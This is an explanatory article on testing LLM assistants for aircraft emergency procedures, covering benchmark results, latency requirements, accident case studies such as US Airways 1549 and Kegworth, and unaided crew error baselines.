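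Accuracy falls quickly as a chain gets longer. If four independent stages are each right 95% of the time, the whole chain is right 81% of the time. To reach 95% overall, each stage would have to be right 98.7% of the time. Likewise, if an LLM has an independent 99% chance of reproducing each line of a 12-line checklist correctly, it gets the whole checklist right about 89% of the time.

In practice, the stages are unlikely to be independent, because an unusual emergency can be hard both to diagnose and to look up. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of 100 emergencies are common and 20 are rare, and that each of two stages is right 99% of the time in the common ones but only 54% of the time in the rare ones. Each stage averages 90%, so multiplying the averages predicts that both will be right in 81% of cases. The actual figure is 84%, because many of the failures fall on the same cases. In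 the rare emergencies, though, both stages are right only 29% of the time. Examiners therefore need to measure the whole chain directly and report unusual cases separately.

### AeroCopilotBench: carrying out the procedure

Yuan and colleagues tested the last step, in which the model operates the aircraft's systems. They wrote 12 scenario templates from the handbooks of the Cessna 172S and Piper PA-44-180, covering emergencies such as engine fires, electrical faults and landing gear that will not extend. They then varied the starting conditions to produce 73 tasks. In each task, the pilot flying gives the model one instruction and takes no further part. The model has up to 48 turns to read instruments, set switches and declare the task finished.

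Each task sets goals for the final state of the aircraft, some of them critical, so the model cannot simply report success. A fire, for example, is a hidden state that the model can neither read nor change directly. The simulated fire goes out, and its warning disappears, only after the model has made the settings that the handbook requires. The 73 tasks also include 259 safety constraints in total, such as never shutting down the engine that still works. If the model breaks a constraint, the violation stands even if the model later corrects the setting. Before the trial, the researchers confirmed that a program that did nothing scored zero on every task and that a reference solution earned full marks without a violation.

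The main measure is the safety-gated success rate, the share of runs in which the model met every goal and broke no constraint at any point. The second is pass^3, the share of tasks on which all three runs succeeded. The table shows the five best of the 12 models and the weakest.

| Model | Safe success, all runs | Success in all three runs | Runs with no safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 97.3% |
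| gemini-3.5-flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 99.5% |
| qwen3.7-max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 90.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 41.1% | 96.3% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 46.1% | 28.8% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12.3% | 2.7% | 79.9% |

GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 159 of its 219 runs (72.6%), and on all three attempts in 39 of the 73 tasks (53%). If it had the same chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded on all three attempts in only 38% of them (0.726³), so its failures were concentrated on certain tasks. But the task alone often didn't predict the result. The 39 reliable tasks account for 117 successes, and the other 42 must come from tasks on which it succeeded once or twice. So the model both succeeded and failed on at least 21 tasks, with the same aircraft, fault and instruction each time.

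Consistency matters in testing as well as success rate. Developers can find a consistent failure in a test and block the assistant from handling that emergency, but an inconsistent assistant may pass the test and then fail in flight. The success rates of gemini-3.5-flash and qwen3.7-max are almost the same, but qwen3.7-max was more consistent.

### Why most failures were incomplete

Most failed runs broke no safety constraint. This was true of 54 of GPT-5.6-sol's 60 failures and 1,308 of the 1,604 failures across all 12 models. This is partly because a run fails if it misses any goal, even a minor switch setting, while the constraints cover only actions that the handbook forbids or requires at the outset. A run that leaves something out is therefore usually incomplete rather than unsafe.

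A run could count as "safe" in this sense even if the aircraft was still in danger. The model missed a critical goal in 516 failed runs, but only 276 incomplete runs involved a violation, so at least 240 of the 516 still counted as safe. These could include runs in which the model gave up while a fire was burning.

Lack of knowledge does not explain all the omissions. Yuan and colleagues recorded 25 omitted steps in GPT-5.6-sol's failed runs, and the model had carried out 22 of them in another run of the same task. They also read all 557 failed runs of four other models. Most commonly, in 54.4% of these runs, the model skipped or undid a step for no visible reason, although it had handled that step properly elsewhere. In 39.1%, the model justified its action with a reason that conflicted with the handbook.

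### An electrical fire in the Cessna

One run by deepseek-v4-pro, on an electrical fire in flight, shows how a single omission can spread through a procedure. The reference solution begins by switching off the standby battery and the main electrical supply. The pilot monitoring then closes the vents, turns off the cabin heat and air, uses the fire extinguisher, and switches off the avionics and remaining electrical loads. The procedure allows fresh air into the cabin and, if the flight needs it, the return of electrical power only after the fire is out and the warning has disappeared.

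The model completed the first part except for switching off the standby battery, on the reasoning that it "should probably stay in ARM for normal operation". Because the battery was still on, the simulated fire kept burning. The model checked the warning panel five more times, and the electrical-fire warning was showing each time. Its explanation was that the light might stay on until the crew reset something. It opened the vents, restored the main power and both avionics circuits, and declared the task complete.

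A missing step had led the model into the wrong branch of the checklist, the one for a fire that is already out. Opening the vents was correct at that point in the checklist but dangerous in that aircraft. By Yuan and colleagues' grouping of the switch settings, the model made nine of the 12 in the reference solution, so a grader who only checked off steps would have given it 75%. Checking against the safety constraints also found five forbidden settings.

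The electrical fire was one of the hardest scenarios. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 47% of its runs, deepseek-v4-pro in 13% and GLM-5.1 in 3%. The other nine models never succeeded.

### When general knowledge contradicts the manual

Some wrong actions had sensible explanations. In a Piper engine fire, three of the four models closed the cowl flap, which controls cooling air through the engine compartment, to starve the fire of oxygen. The handbook says to open it. In the Cessna electrical fire, all four opened the vents early to clear smoke. For excessive voltage in the Cessna, the handbook says to switch off an avionics circuit, but all four left it on to keep the radios and navigation.

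The propeller overspeed case was similar. The Piper handbook says to reduce power and airspeed and keep the engine running below 2,700 rpm, but three models shut the engine down. One did so at 2,710 rpm, reasoning that the device that regulates propeller speed had failed.

A crew would find such errors hard to catch, because the explanations sound like good airmanship. Across the 12 models, a 10-point rise in overall success went with a rise of only about 4 points on the 20 tasks in these four scenarios, compared with about 12 points on the other 53. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 40% of its runs on the 20 tasks, compared with 80% on a matched set that was equally difficult for weaker models. It succeeded in all six runs of the Cessna engine fire but in only one of 12 runs of the Piper engine fire. The researchers did not analyze its reasoning, so it is unclear whether the cowl flap caused the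 difference.

### What AeroCopilotBench leaves out

The benchmark tests whether models can recall a procedure and carry it out with no human to notice a mistake, so the 72.6% is not a retrieval score. The models had neither the handbook text nor a tool for searching checklists. Both handbooks are public, so the models may have seen them in training.

An assistant given the handbook might well avoid the cowl-flap error, since the handbook states the correct setting. The text is less certain to prevent the omissions, because the models had often performed the same steps in other runs. Researchers could test this by repeating the 73 tasks twice, once with the correct checklist supplied and once with a search tool. The first repeat would show how many failures came from poor recall, and the difference between the two would show how many the search added.

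The scores also date quickly. The 12 models included none from Anthropic, and stronger models have appeared since.

### Question-and-answer tests

Most other aviation tests grade answers to questions. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) has 300 multiple-choice questions, mainly on airport ground operations and on international and US regulations. The best of 44 models, GPT-5.5, got 82.7% right. The paper compares this with about 95% for human experts, but that figure comes from a small group of conference visitors who answered some of the questions. Pre-Flight deliberately excludes safety-critical functions, so its scores cannot show whether an assistant is fit for emergencies.

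Two of its findings do apply to tests of procedure retrieval. Brooker and Hughes looked at the questions that all 31 models had failed, and found that in two cases the official answer was wrong. Looking for questions where models strongly agree on an answer that differs from the key is an easy way to find mistakes in a test. In another case, the models were wrong. As with the cowl flap, nearly all of them gave the usual answer instead of the document's specific one, choosing to place safety cones at an aircraft's wingtips when the source manual requires one under the tail.

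Zhuorui Zhang and colleagues published AviationCopilot in 2026 and describe it in their title as a copilot "inspired by human pilot training". Yuan and colleagues classify its test set, OpenAviation, as static question answering, with no cockpit for the model to operate. The ALUE benchmark, from the research organization MITRE and the FAA, tests understanding of aerospace language. MITRE lists as future work tasks that require a model to consult aircraft manuals, for example to find flap and thrust settings.

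*PilotBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models on predicting an aircraft's next position and attitude from 708 recorded flight segments. In a smaller comparison, conventional forecasting software was more accurate than the LLMs, whose errors grew in climb and approach. This is a reason to leave flight-path prediction to other software, but the benchmark does not test whether a model can retrieve the right checklist. The instruction-following part of its combined score measures whether the output is complete, valid and correctly formatted.

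Yuan and colleagues compared knowledge with execution by giving six of the models they tested 1,200 multiple-choice questions drawn from flight manuals, regulations and the two handbooks. The models answered between 74% and 89% correctly, but their success rates in the simulated cockpit ranged from 12% to 59%. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored about the same as deepseek-v4-pro on the questions, yet it succeeded in only 18.7% of its cockpit runs, compared with 46.1% for deepseek-v4-pro.

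## How quickly advice must arrive

A correct checklist can still reach the crew too late to use. The relevant measure is end-to-end latency, the time from the first sign of trouble until the crew has understood and checked the advice. The model's response time is only part of this latency.

First, the crew or the software must notice the problem, and a pilot or an automatic trigger must query the assistant. The software then searches the documents, and the model generates a reply. The crew reads or listens to the reply, then checks it against the instruments. The definition excludes the time needed to act on the advice, but the crew needs that time too, and some procedures include waits of 30 seconds.

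*AnovaX* (2026), a paper on a voice assistant for ordinary computers, gives a rough idea of how long each step of a spoken exchange takes. In a session log, recognizing a short spoken phrase took 0.6 to 1.4 seconds, the language model took 0.7 to 2.0 seconds, and producing and speaking a ten-word reply took 1.2 to 2.0 seconds. These add up to 2.5 to 5.4 seconds, with the model taking about a third of the total. At the same rate of speech, a 100-word reply would take 12 to 20 seconds to deliver, so a developer might save more time by shortening replies than by using a faster model.

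Searching adds little delay by comparison. *VoiceAgentRAG* (2026) puts the typical network delay for searching a remote database at 50 to 300 milliseconds. This is a problem for the paper's goal of natural-feeling conversation, which it says requires replies within 200 milliseconds, but natural conversation matters less to a crew in an emergency than a short answer it can check.

### What researchers have measured

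Few researchers have published response times for cockpit assistants. *AIRHILT* (Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues, 2025) reports them for an assistant that warns of simulated runway conflicts, such as a takeoff clearance for a runway on which another aircraft is about to land. The assistant uses radio audio, camera images and the positions that aircraft broadcast. The researchers recorded the start and end of each stage on a single clock and ran each type of conflict ten times, with varying radio noise and visibility.

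On average, the spoken warning began 7.66 seconds after the conflict started. Speech recognition took 5.88 seconds, image analysis 0.4 seconds and speech generation 0.9 seconds, with some stages running in parallel. Fixed rules decided when to warn, and the language model only worded the message. The researchers had not tried to make the system fast, and they measured the delay only to the first audible sound, which leaves out the time a pilot would need to understand the warning. They did not test mechanical failures.

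Language models alone can be quicker. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), the median time per turn ranged from 0.26 seconds for a small model on local hardware to 1.74 seconds for a larger one reached over a network. But an assistant may need many turns to work through an emergency. In the simulated cockpit of Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5.6-sol averaged 13.4 turns and 51.4 tool calls per task. Their main results don't include times in seconds. At 1.74 seconds per turn, a figure from a different model and task, GPT-5.6-sol would need about 23 seconds per task, and gemini-3.5-flash, which averaged 34.7 turns, would need about a minute. Gemini-3.5-flash succeeded about as often as qwen3.7-max, which averaged only 13.3 turns.

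In *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*, Hickman quotes a developer who says their assistant returns guidance "within seconds", but gives no measurement. *AviationLMM* (2026) proposes a design target of 100 to 500 milliseconds for flight-deck alerts in the system it outlines.

### How much time an emergency allows

The table sorts emergencies by how much time they usually leave for advice. The boundaries are a proposal, and the same failure can fall in different rows depending on the aircraft's height and phase of flight.

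| Time available | Typical emergencies | What advice could do |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Rejected takeoff, stall near the ground, engine failure just after takeoff | Nothing before the first actions, which must come from training |
| Minutes | Fire, smoke, loss of all thrust at low height | Open the right checklist or give a short prompt once the crew has control |
| Tens of minutes or more | Fuel leak or hydraulic failure in cruise | Analyze the failure, compare airports and check landing distance |

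In a rejected takeoff, the crew abandons the takeoff and stops on the runway. At 140 knots, an illustrative speed for late in the takeoff roll, an airliner covers 72 meters every second. Ten seconds spent waiting for advice would use 720 meters of runway. After an engine failure just after takeoff in the Cessna 172S, the first step is to set the right gliding speed, 70 knots with the flaps up. In the handbook text that Yuan and colleagues reproduce, this step is in bold, which marks it as a memory item.

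The time available to deal with a fire depends on where it is burning and whether the crew can put it out. The crew has to start the first actions without advice, but an assistant could help with the decisions that follow. After an engine fire in the Cessna, for example, the handbook procedure is to make a forced landing without trying to restart the engine.

An assistant is best suited to the longest emergencies. The crew of Qantas Flight 32 spent about 50 minutes on the initial procedures, so even an analysis that took two minutes could have been useful. A hydraulic failure on final approach, as in one of the LeRAAT scenarios, leaves far less time.

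### US Airways 1549: three and a half minutes

On January 15, 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320 with 155 people aboard, hit a flock of geese 2,818 feet above the ground, about two minutes after taking off from New York's LaGuardia Airport. Both engines lost almost all thrust. The crew ditched in the Hudson River 3 minutes and 32 seconds after the bird strike, and everyone survived. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) gives the times to the second.

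Three seconds after the strike, the captain noticed both engines losing speed. He switched on the ignition at 8 seconds, started the auxiliary power unit (a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity) at 10 seconds, and took over the controls at 12 seconds. At 17 seconds he called for the checklist for loss of thrust in both engines, and at 39 seconds the first officer began reading it.

Instant retrieval could therefore have saved at most 22 seconds. It would probably have saved less, since the captain recalled asking for the checklist and seeing that the first officer already had it out. The checklist itself was a bigger problem, because Airbus had designed it for failures above 20,000 feet and it ran to three pages. Part 1 called for an airspeed of 300 knots to restart the engines, but the aircraft never exceeded 214 knots after the strike. It also included two 30-second waits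 before the crew could turn the engine switches back on.

According to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the pilots completed nine of the 15 steps in part 1 and none of parts 2 and 3. The NTSB puts this at about a third of the checklist. The ditching instructions were in part 3, which called for configuring the aircraft before it descended through 3,000 feet, roughly the height at which it had hit the birds. An assistant that quoted the approved checklist perfectly would have given the crew the same unsuitable instructions. It could have helped only if it had directed the crew to the ditching steps, or if the manufacturer had written a checklist for low altitude, which the NTSB recommended after the accident.

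How late advice could have come depends on what it was. These limits are estimates from the NTSB's timeline and simulator runs.

| Advice | When it would have become useless | Time after the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Return to LaGuardia | At some point before the delay tested in the simulator | Less than 35 seconds |
| Stop trying to restart the engines | When the first officer reported that the last attempt had failed | 153 seconds |
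| Prepare the flaps for ditching | When the captain called for flaps | About 154 seconds |

In the simulator, pilots who turned towards an airport immediately landed successfully in eight of 15 runs. These pilots knew what was coming, so the runs did not include the time needed to recognize the failure and choose a course. The investigators tried one run with a 35-second delay, and it failed. One run is not enough to establish the exact limit, but it suggests that advice to turn back would have been dangerous by then, because the aircraft could have come down short of the runway in a crowded city.

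If an assistant had waited for the captain's request at 17 seconds, less than 18 seconds would have remained for it to reply and for the crew to check the reply and turn. One that started automatically might have met that deadline. It would still have had to judge correctly whether the aircraft could glide that far, and even immediate turns failed almost half the time.

Advice against restarting the engines had a longer deadline. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds on restart attempts that could not work, because the pilots could not fix the damage. To save all of that time, the advice would have had to arrive before he first switched off an engine, about 80 seconds after the strike. But the engine sensors could show that there was a problem without showing what kind of damage had caused it, so a faster model would still have lacked that information.

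Spoken advice would also have had to compete with the ground-proximity systems, which issued 15 alerts in 85 seconds near the end of the flight. These systems also suppressed the aircraft's low-speed warning, and the captain flew the last 200 feet of the descent 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that gives a proper margin above a stall. The NTSB attributed his difficulty in holding the intended speed partly to workload and stress.

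### The response times that certification assumed

When manufacturers certify an aircraft, they may assume that pilots will respond correctly to some failures. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, criticized how Boeing had used such assumptions for the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft, Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, had crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

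In each accident, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) then moved the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could counter this with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could act again five seconds after they released the switches. To prevent this, they had to cut off the electric motor that moved the stabilizer.

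Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognize the unwanted movement and counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately act to relieve the force on the controls and follow the memorized procedure. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions. The passage the NTSB quotes from it includes the phrase "immediate action" but no number of seconds.

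Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator, but the simulation reproduced only the stabilizer movement, not the sensor fault that caused it. The pilots therefore did not face the fault's other effects, such as the stick shaker (a stall warning that vibrates the control column) and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect the pilots' response.

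The crews' actual responses varied. On the Ethiopian flight, the first automatic movement lasted nine seconds. The captain began to counter it about 12 seconds after it started and corrected only part of it. On the Lion Air flight, more than 20 automatic movements came in the last six minutes. The crew countered the movements repeatedly but did not fully counter the last few. On the same aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault. After several automatic movements, that captain cut off the motor, and the crew flew on with manual trim and landed.

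An emergency can have two deadlines. The pilots had to correct each movement within seconds, but the crew of Flight 610 had nearly eight minutes to find the procedure that would stop the movements. Advice could have helped them find it. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop standards for diagnostic tools that show pilots which action to take first, and then require such tools on airliners. The recommendation does not specify how the tools should work, and it does not favor language models.

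Developers of AI assistants could easily repeat Boeing's mistake. When they claim that advice will arrive in time, they make an assumption about how long pilots take to read and check it. To test that assumption, examiners need to time crews in a simulator that reproduces every alert the real fault would set off.

### What a latency requirement must state

A requirement must first specify when timing starts and stops. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), a study of a voice assistant, timed spoken requests from when the user stopped talking and excluded the time needed to summarize the result and speak it. A cockpit requirement that used the same start and end points would miss much of the delay the crew experienced.

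The requirement also needs to limit a high percentile of response times rather than the average. In the same study, 74 requests for short tasks averaged 1.6 seconds and six requests for multi-step tasks averaged 43.4 seconds, so the overall average of 4.7 seconds describes neither group. Because multi-step tasks made up 7.5% of the requests, a 95th percentile would reflect the long waits, while a median, like those in the air traffic control study, would not. Emergencies may well resemble the slow cases, since they tend to involve more data and longer procedures than routine questions.

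As with accuracy, examiners should measure the whole chain rather than each stage separately. If five independent stages each meet their time limit in 95% of cases, all five meet their limits in only 77%. However, a fast stage can sometimes make up for a slow one, whereas a correct stage cannot make up for an earlier error.

A cockpit response-time requirement should count every missing answer as a missed deadline. The Qwen-Audio paper compares response times only on tasks that all four tested methods completed, which is reasonable for comparing methods but doesn't measure how long a user waits when no answer comes. When time runs out, the assistant should tell the crew that it has no advice, so that they stop waiting. It should also discard a late answer if the aircraft's state has changed since the crew asked the question.

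An assistant must meet the deadline even without a data link. LeRAAT relies on a remote model, so it could not give advice if the connection were lost. Ordinary radio can also fail during an emergency. On Flight 1549, the controller never received the captain's "mayday" because another pilot was transmitting on the same frequency.

*Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (Dantas, 2026) shows that an assistant can run without any connection. Its system, MATE, stores its documents and a fairly small language model on one computer. Three Brazilian fighter pilots rated its response time five out of five compared with searching the text by hand. Dantas did not report the time in seconds, and the voice module was still too heavy for routine use in flight.

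The pilots rated the relevance of the retrieved passages lower, at 3.67. MATE selects five passages, but only about three fit in full in the model's input. Limits like this are a reason to test accuracy and speed in the same offline configuration. Otherwise, a developer could report the accuracy of a large remote model and the speed of a small local one, even though no crew would have a system with both.

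Finally, the assistant must not interrupt pilots during memory items. The US Airways handbook that applied to Flight 1549 told pilots to control the aircraft, identify the problem and complete any immediate actions before starting the longer procedure. An assistant could search during those first steps and stay silent until the crew was ready, so that some of its response time would not delay them. VoiceAgentRAG similarly prepares for a user's likely next question. The assistant would need a reliable signal that the crew had finished, such as a spoken request for the checklist.

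An illustrative requirement might state that, after an alert for loss of thrust in both engines, the assistant must display the approved checklist within three seconds in 99% of cases, without a data link. If it cannot, it must display "no advice" at three seconds. It must make no sound until a pilot asks for the checklist. A separate simulator test would measure how long crews need to understand and check what it displays.

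### A quick partial answer or a slower checked one

Checking an answer before showing it makes the assistant more reliable but slower. Suppose a quick answer arrives in 3 seconds and is wrong 10% of the time, while a checked answer arrives in 20 seconds and is wrong 4% of the time. If W is again the harm from a wrong answer and D is the harm from each second of delay, waiting is better when

(0.10 − 0.04) × W > 17 × D,

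which means that a wrong answer must do more harm than about 280 seconds of delay. For a slow fuel leak in cruise, it easily could, because a wrong diagnosis might send the crew away from the nearest suitable airport and a few seconds matter little. The formula assumes that every second costs the same. That fails near a deadline, as on Flight 1549, where a few seconds could decide whether the aircraft could still reach a runway.

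An assistant can also give its answer in two stages. The Qwen-Audio system answers short requests directly and passes longer ones to a background process. This cut the average time for multi-step tasks from 67.7 to 43.4 seconds and added about a tenth of a second to short requests. In a cockpit, the first stage could open the approved checklist, and the second could compare airports or look for evidence against the diagnosis.

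The first answer should contain only what the assistant can support at that point. The assistant should not recommend shutting down an engine until the slower check is complete, because the crew may be unable to restart it. If the second answer contradicts the first, the assistant must say so clearly and identify which earlier advice it is withdrawing. Otherwise, the crew could keep following the first answer.

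## How well crews perform without an AI assistant

Whether an assistant is accurate enough depends on how often crews make the same mistakes without it. An assistant that chooses the wrong checklist in one emergency out of 20 might help crews who do so in one out of 10, but it is a hazard to crews who do so in one out of 1,000. A fair comparison needs an unaided baseline, which is the measured performance of comparable crews with their present tools and no AI assistant.

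Researchers have studied how crews handle emergencies using pilots' incident reports, simulator sessions and accidents, but nobody has published a general baseline. The results depend heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose and what they counted as an error.

### Familiar and unfamiliar emergencies

Crews do much better in emergencies they have practiced. In *Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, Burian and Barshi (2003) reviewed slightly more than 250 reports from January 1999 to July 2000 that pilots had voluntarily sent to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. Of these, 107 described a relevant emergency or abnormal situation. The reviewers called 22 of the 107 "textbook" cases, which usually involved a single malfunction that crews practice often and that has a good checklist.

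Burian, Barshi and Dismukes (2005), in *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, report that people handled 19 of the 22 textbook emergencies well (86%), but only six of the 85 non-textbook ones (7%).

The 7% is not a success rate for crews, because the reviewers also counted a case as badly handled if the checklist was poor or someone outside the cockpit caused the problem. Pilots may also be more likely to report a flight that went badly. The reports are more useful for showing the kinds of mistakes that occur. One crew misread a checklist and landed with the flaps at 30 degrees instead of 20. When the landing gear would not extend, another pilot went through the procedure for that problem six times in a row. Some crews skipped items on purpose, and some stopped partway because the problem seemed to be over.

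Simulators allow a fairer comparison because researchers can give every pilot the same failure. In one Boeing 747 experiment, 18 airline pilots responded well to stalls, wind shear and engine failures that came as they had in training. When the same events came unexpectedly, the pilots' responses were less appropriate and varied much more. A baseline taken from routine training checks would therefore overstate how well crews perform in a real emergency.

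*Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) describes a simpler experiment by Au from 2005. Sixteen Boeing 737 pilots sat in front of a poster of the cockpit while Au described five failures, none of which had its own warning light. The pilots could use the handbook and were under little stress, but they still had trouble identifying the cause and choosing the procedure. Some used the wrong checklist, and others added steps, left steps out or did them in the wrong order. The review gives no counts for these errors, and a spoken description is a poor substitute for the sound and feel of a failing engine.

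### When one engine malfunctions

The most detailed count of crew errors comes from *Propulsion System Malfunction Plus Inappropriate Crew Response* (Sallee and Gibbons, 1998), an aerospace industry study of engine malfunctions. It reports 79 events on jet airliners between 1959 and 1996 in which the crew responded inappropriately to a single engine problem that should have been manageable. Of these events, 34 were accidents.

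Crews rejected a takeoff in 30 of the events, usually when the aircraft was already going too fast to stop safely. They shut down or throttled back a working engine in 27 and lost control in 14. The other eight events were of different kinds. The most common symptom was a compressor surge, in which the airflow inside the engine breaks down. At high power the noise resembles a shotgun blast ten feet away, and most crews had never heard it in training or in flight.

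Human factors specialists found 218 errors in the 79 events and sorted them by the stage at which the crew went wrong.

| Stage | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the problem | 18 | 8% |
| Interpreting what was happening | 81 | 37% |
| Choosing a strategy or procedure | 47 | 22% |
| Carrying out the action | 72 | 33% |

An assistant that diagnoses and retrieves procedures would address the two middle stages, which account for 59% of the errors. It could do much less about the one-third of errors that crews made while carrying out an action, such as moving the wrong switch. Each event had 2.8 errors on average, so preventing one would not always have changed the outcome.

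By contrast, 63% of the 75 events on turboprop aircraft involved a loss of control. The crew shut down an engine in 13 of the 75, and six times it was the wrong one. Three of those six happened on training flights, after an instructor had deliberately throttled back the other engine.

These figures cover only crews that had already made errors, so they don't measure how often crews make them. Sallee and Gibbons say that crews recognize and handle the vast majority of engine malfunctions properly. They add that engines had become much more reliable over 20 years, while the rate of these accidents per departure had stayed about the same. That suggests crews were mishandling a larger share of the malfunctions they met, perhaps because they met so few. The study's estimate is 0.7 to 0.9 in a pilot's whole career.

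Crew response was still among the main sources of risk after the 1990s, particularly outside scheduled airline service, according to the FAA's *CAAM lessons learned*. The paper describes an industry review of the most severe engine-related events from 2001 to 2012, with a less formal check of events up to 2016.

### Kegworth and TransAsia 235

On January 8, 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 was climbing on its way from London to Belfast when a fan blade in its left engine broke. The crew felt heavy vibration and smelled smoke. They throttled back the right engine, which was working normally, and later shut it down. The aircraft crashed near the village of Kegworth, just short of the runway at East Midlands Airport, and 47 of the 126 people aboard died.

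The crew had misleading evidence that they were right. When they disconnected the autothrottle and reduced power on the right engine, the left engine stopped surging, and the noise and shaking died down. The instruments still showed high vibration on the left, but the gauges were small, and the pilots did not take in what they showed. Several people in the cabin had seen flames from the left engine, but nobody told the pilots. The captain began to review what had happened, but radio calls interrupted him. The damaged engine kept running until the final approach.

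At Kegworth, an assistant that compared the vibration readings would have had nearly 20 minutes to question the crew's diagnosis. Sallee and Gibbons found 27 cases in which a jet crew had shut down or throttled back a working engine. Only one was fatal, and its recorded symptoms match those at Kegworth. Crews therefore often survive even a serious misdiagnosis, and most of these mistakes don't appear in a count of accidents.

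On February 4, 2015, shortly after TransAsia Airways Flight 235 took off from Taipei, a faulty signal caused the propeller of the ATR 72-600's right engine to feather, so that engine stopped producing thrust. The warning display correctly identified engine 2, the right engine. Within seconds the captain, who was flying, announced that he was pulling back engine 1, the left engine. The other pilot asked him to wait and cross-check, but the captain reduced the left engine's power, and the crew then shut it down. The captain realized the mistake just before the aircraft hit a viaduct and crashed into a river, about two minutes after the warning. Of the 58 people aboard, 43 died.

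An assistant that named the right-hand engine would only have repeated what the screen already showed. It could have prevented this accident only by getting the captain to stop and look, or by clearly warning him that he was moving the wrong lever. An assistant that did neither could still score full marks for diagnostic accuracy by naming the correct engine.

A second pilot does not reliably catch such errors. The NTSB's *Errors made by captains and first officers in accident flights* (1994) covers about 70 cases in which one pilot failed to notice or challenge an error. In 53 of them (76%), the board considered the missed error a cause of the accident. Flights on which the second pilot catches the error rarely become accidents, so 76% is not the rate at which second pilots miss errors.

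### Why accident records make a poor baseline

Accident records are a biased sample of crew performance. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) compares them to the bullet holes on bombers that returned from missions in the Second World War. The holes showed where an aircraft could be hit and still get home, so the statistician Abraham Wald recommended armor for the places without holes. Accident records mostly leave out the successes, because investigators rarely study flights on which the crew dealt with the problem.

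There are many such flights. Observers who rode along on normal airline flights found an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of them. Holbrook and colleagues also give the risk of a fatal accident on a commercial jet flight as 2 in 10 million. Even if every fatal accident had followed a malfunction, the fatal share of flights with one would be

0.0000002 ÷ 0.20 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

Most of these malfunctions were surely minor, and this rate measures deaths rather than errors. Ignoring it and looking only at accidents would still be a mistake. Chandra and colleagues cite a study by Roelen and Wever of 476 accidents between 1990 and 2000. Crews responded inappropriately in 25% of the accidents involving older aircraft and 4% of those involving the latest aircraft. Because the study covers only accidents, neither percentage is the chance that a crew will mishandle a failure.

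The share of accidents that involve crew error can be much higher than the rate at which crews err. Suppose crews face 10,000 malfunctions and respond wrongly to 100 of them. Five of those 100 end in accidents, and so do five of the other 9,900. Crew error then appears in half of the accidents, although crews erred in only 1% of the malfunctions. A developer who used the 50% as the baseline could claim that an assistant with a 10% error rate erred one-fifth as often as crews, when it actually erred ten times as often.

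Holbrook and colleagues similarly object that the case for removing pilots altogether leaves out the accidents pilots prevent. Analysts link human error to as many as 80% of accidents, and Uber concluded in its plan for air taxis that full autonomy would be the safest way to operate. But an autonomous system would also have to prevent the accidents that pilots prevent now, and hardly anyone records how often pilots do this.

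The results also depend on what counts as an error. Roelen and Wever counted a response as inappropriate if it departed from the manufacturer's procedure, even when the crew had correctly followed a different procedure from their own airline. Examiners who compare a crew with an assistant must judge both by the same rules.

### What human reliability tables offer

Engineers who lack measured error rates can use human reliability tables, which give estimates for different kinds of tasks. One well-known set, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), came from work on US nuclear power plants in the 1980s. In THERP, the chance that a person will omit a given step from a long written procedure is about 1% without checkboxes and about 0.3% with them. These tables help designers find a procedure's weak points and compare two layouts before anyone builds a simulator.

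The estimates apply poorly to cockpits. THERP's standard curve for diagnosis assumes that a control-room team is certain to fail in the first minute and still has a 10% chance of failure after ten minutes, but the captain of US Airways Flight 1549 noticed the engine trouble within seconds. Pilots also practice a small set of emergencies far more often than others. Fear, noise and the work of flying the aircraft can make even simple tasks harder.

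A British method, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), lets the analyst adjust for such conditions. The analyst starts with a basic error rate and multiplies it by a factor for each condition that makes the task harder:

error rate = basic rate × [(m₁ − 1) × a₁ + 1] × [(m₂ − 1) × a₂ + 1] × …

Here m is the largest effect the condition can have, and a is the analyst's judgment, from 0 to 1, of how strongly it applies. For following a procedure with some checking, the basic error rate is 0.3%. Time pressure can multiply it by up to 11 and unfamiliarity by up to 17. If the analyst judges that both conditions apply at a tenth of full strength, the estimated error rate is 1.6%, and at half strength it is 16%. An assistant with a 5% error rate would look worse than the crew in the first case and much better in the second, although only the analyst's judgment has changed.

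### Which crew to compare with

Even good measurements would not determine which crew should be the standard. The rates below are invented to show how an assistant that makes serious errors in eight out of 100 emergencies would compare with four possible baselines.

| Baseline | Serious errors per 100 emergencies | Verdict on the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Single pilot with a paper handbook | 20 | Much better |
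| Average two-pilot crew across a mixed fleet | 10 | Slightly better |
| Two pilots with an electronic checklist | 5 | Worse |
| Best crews | 2 | Much worse |

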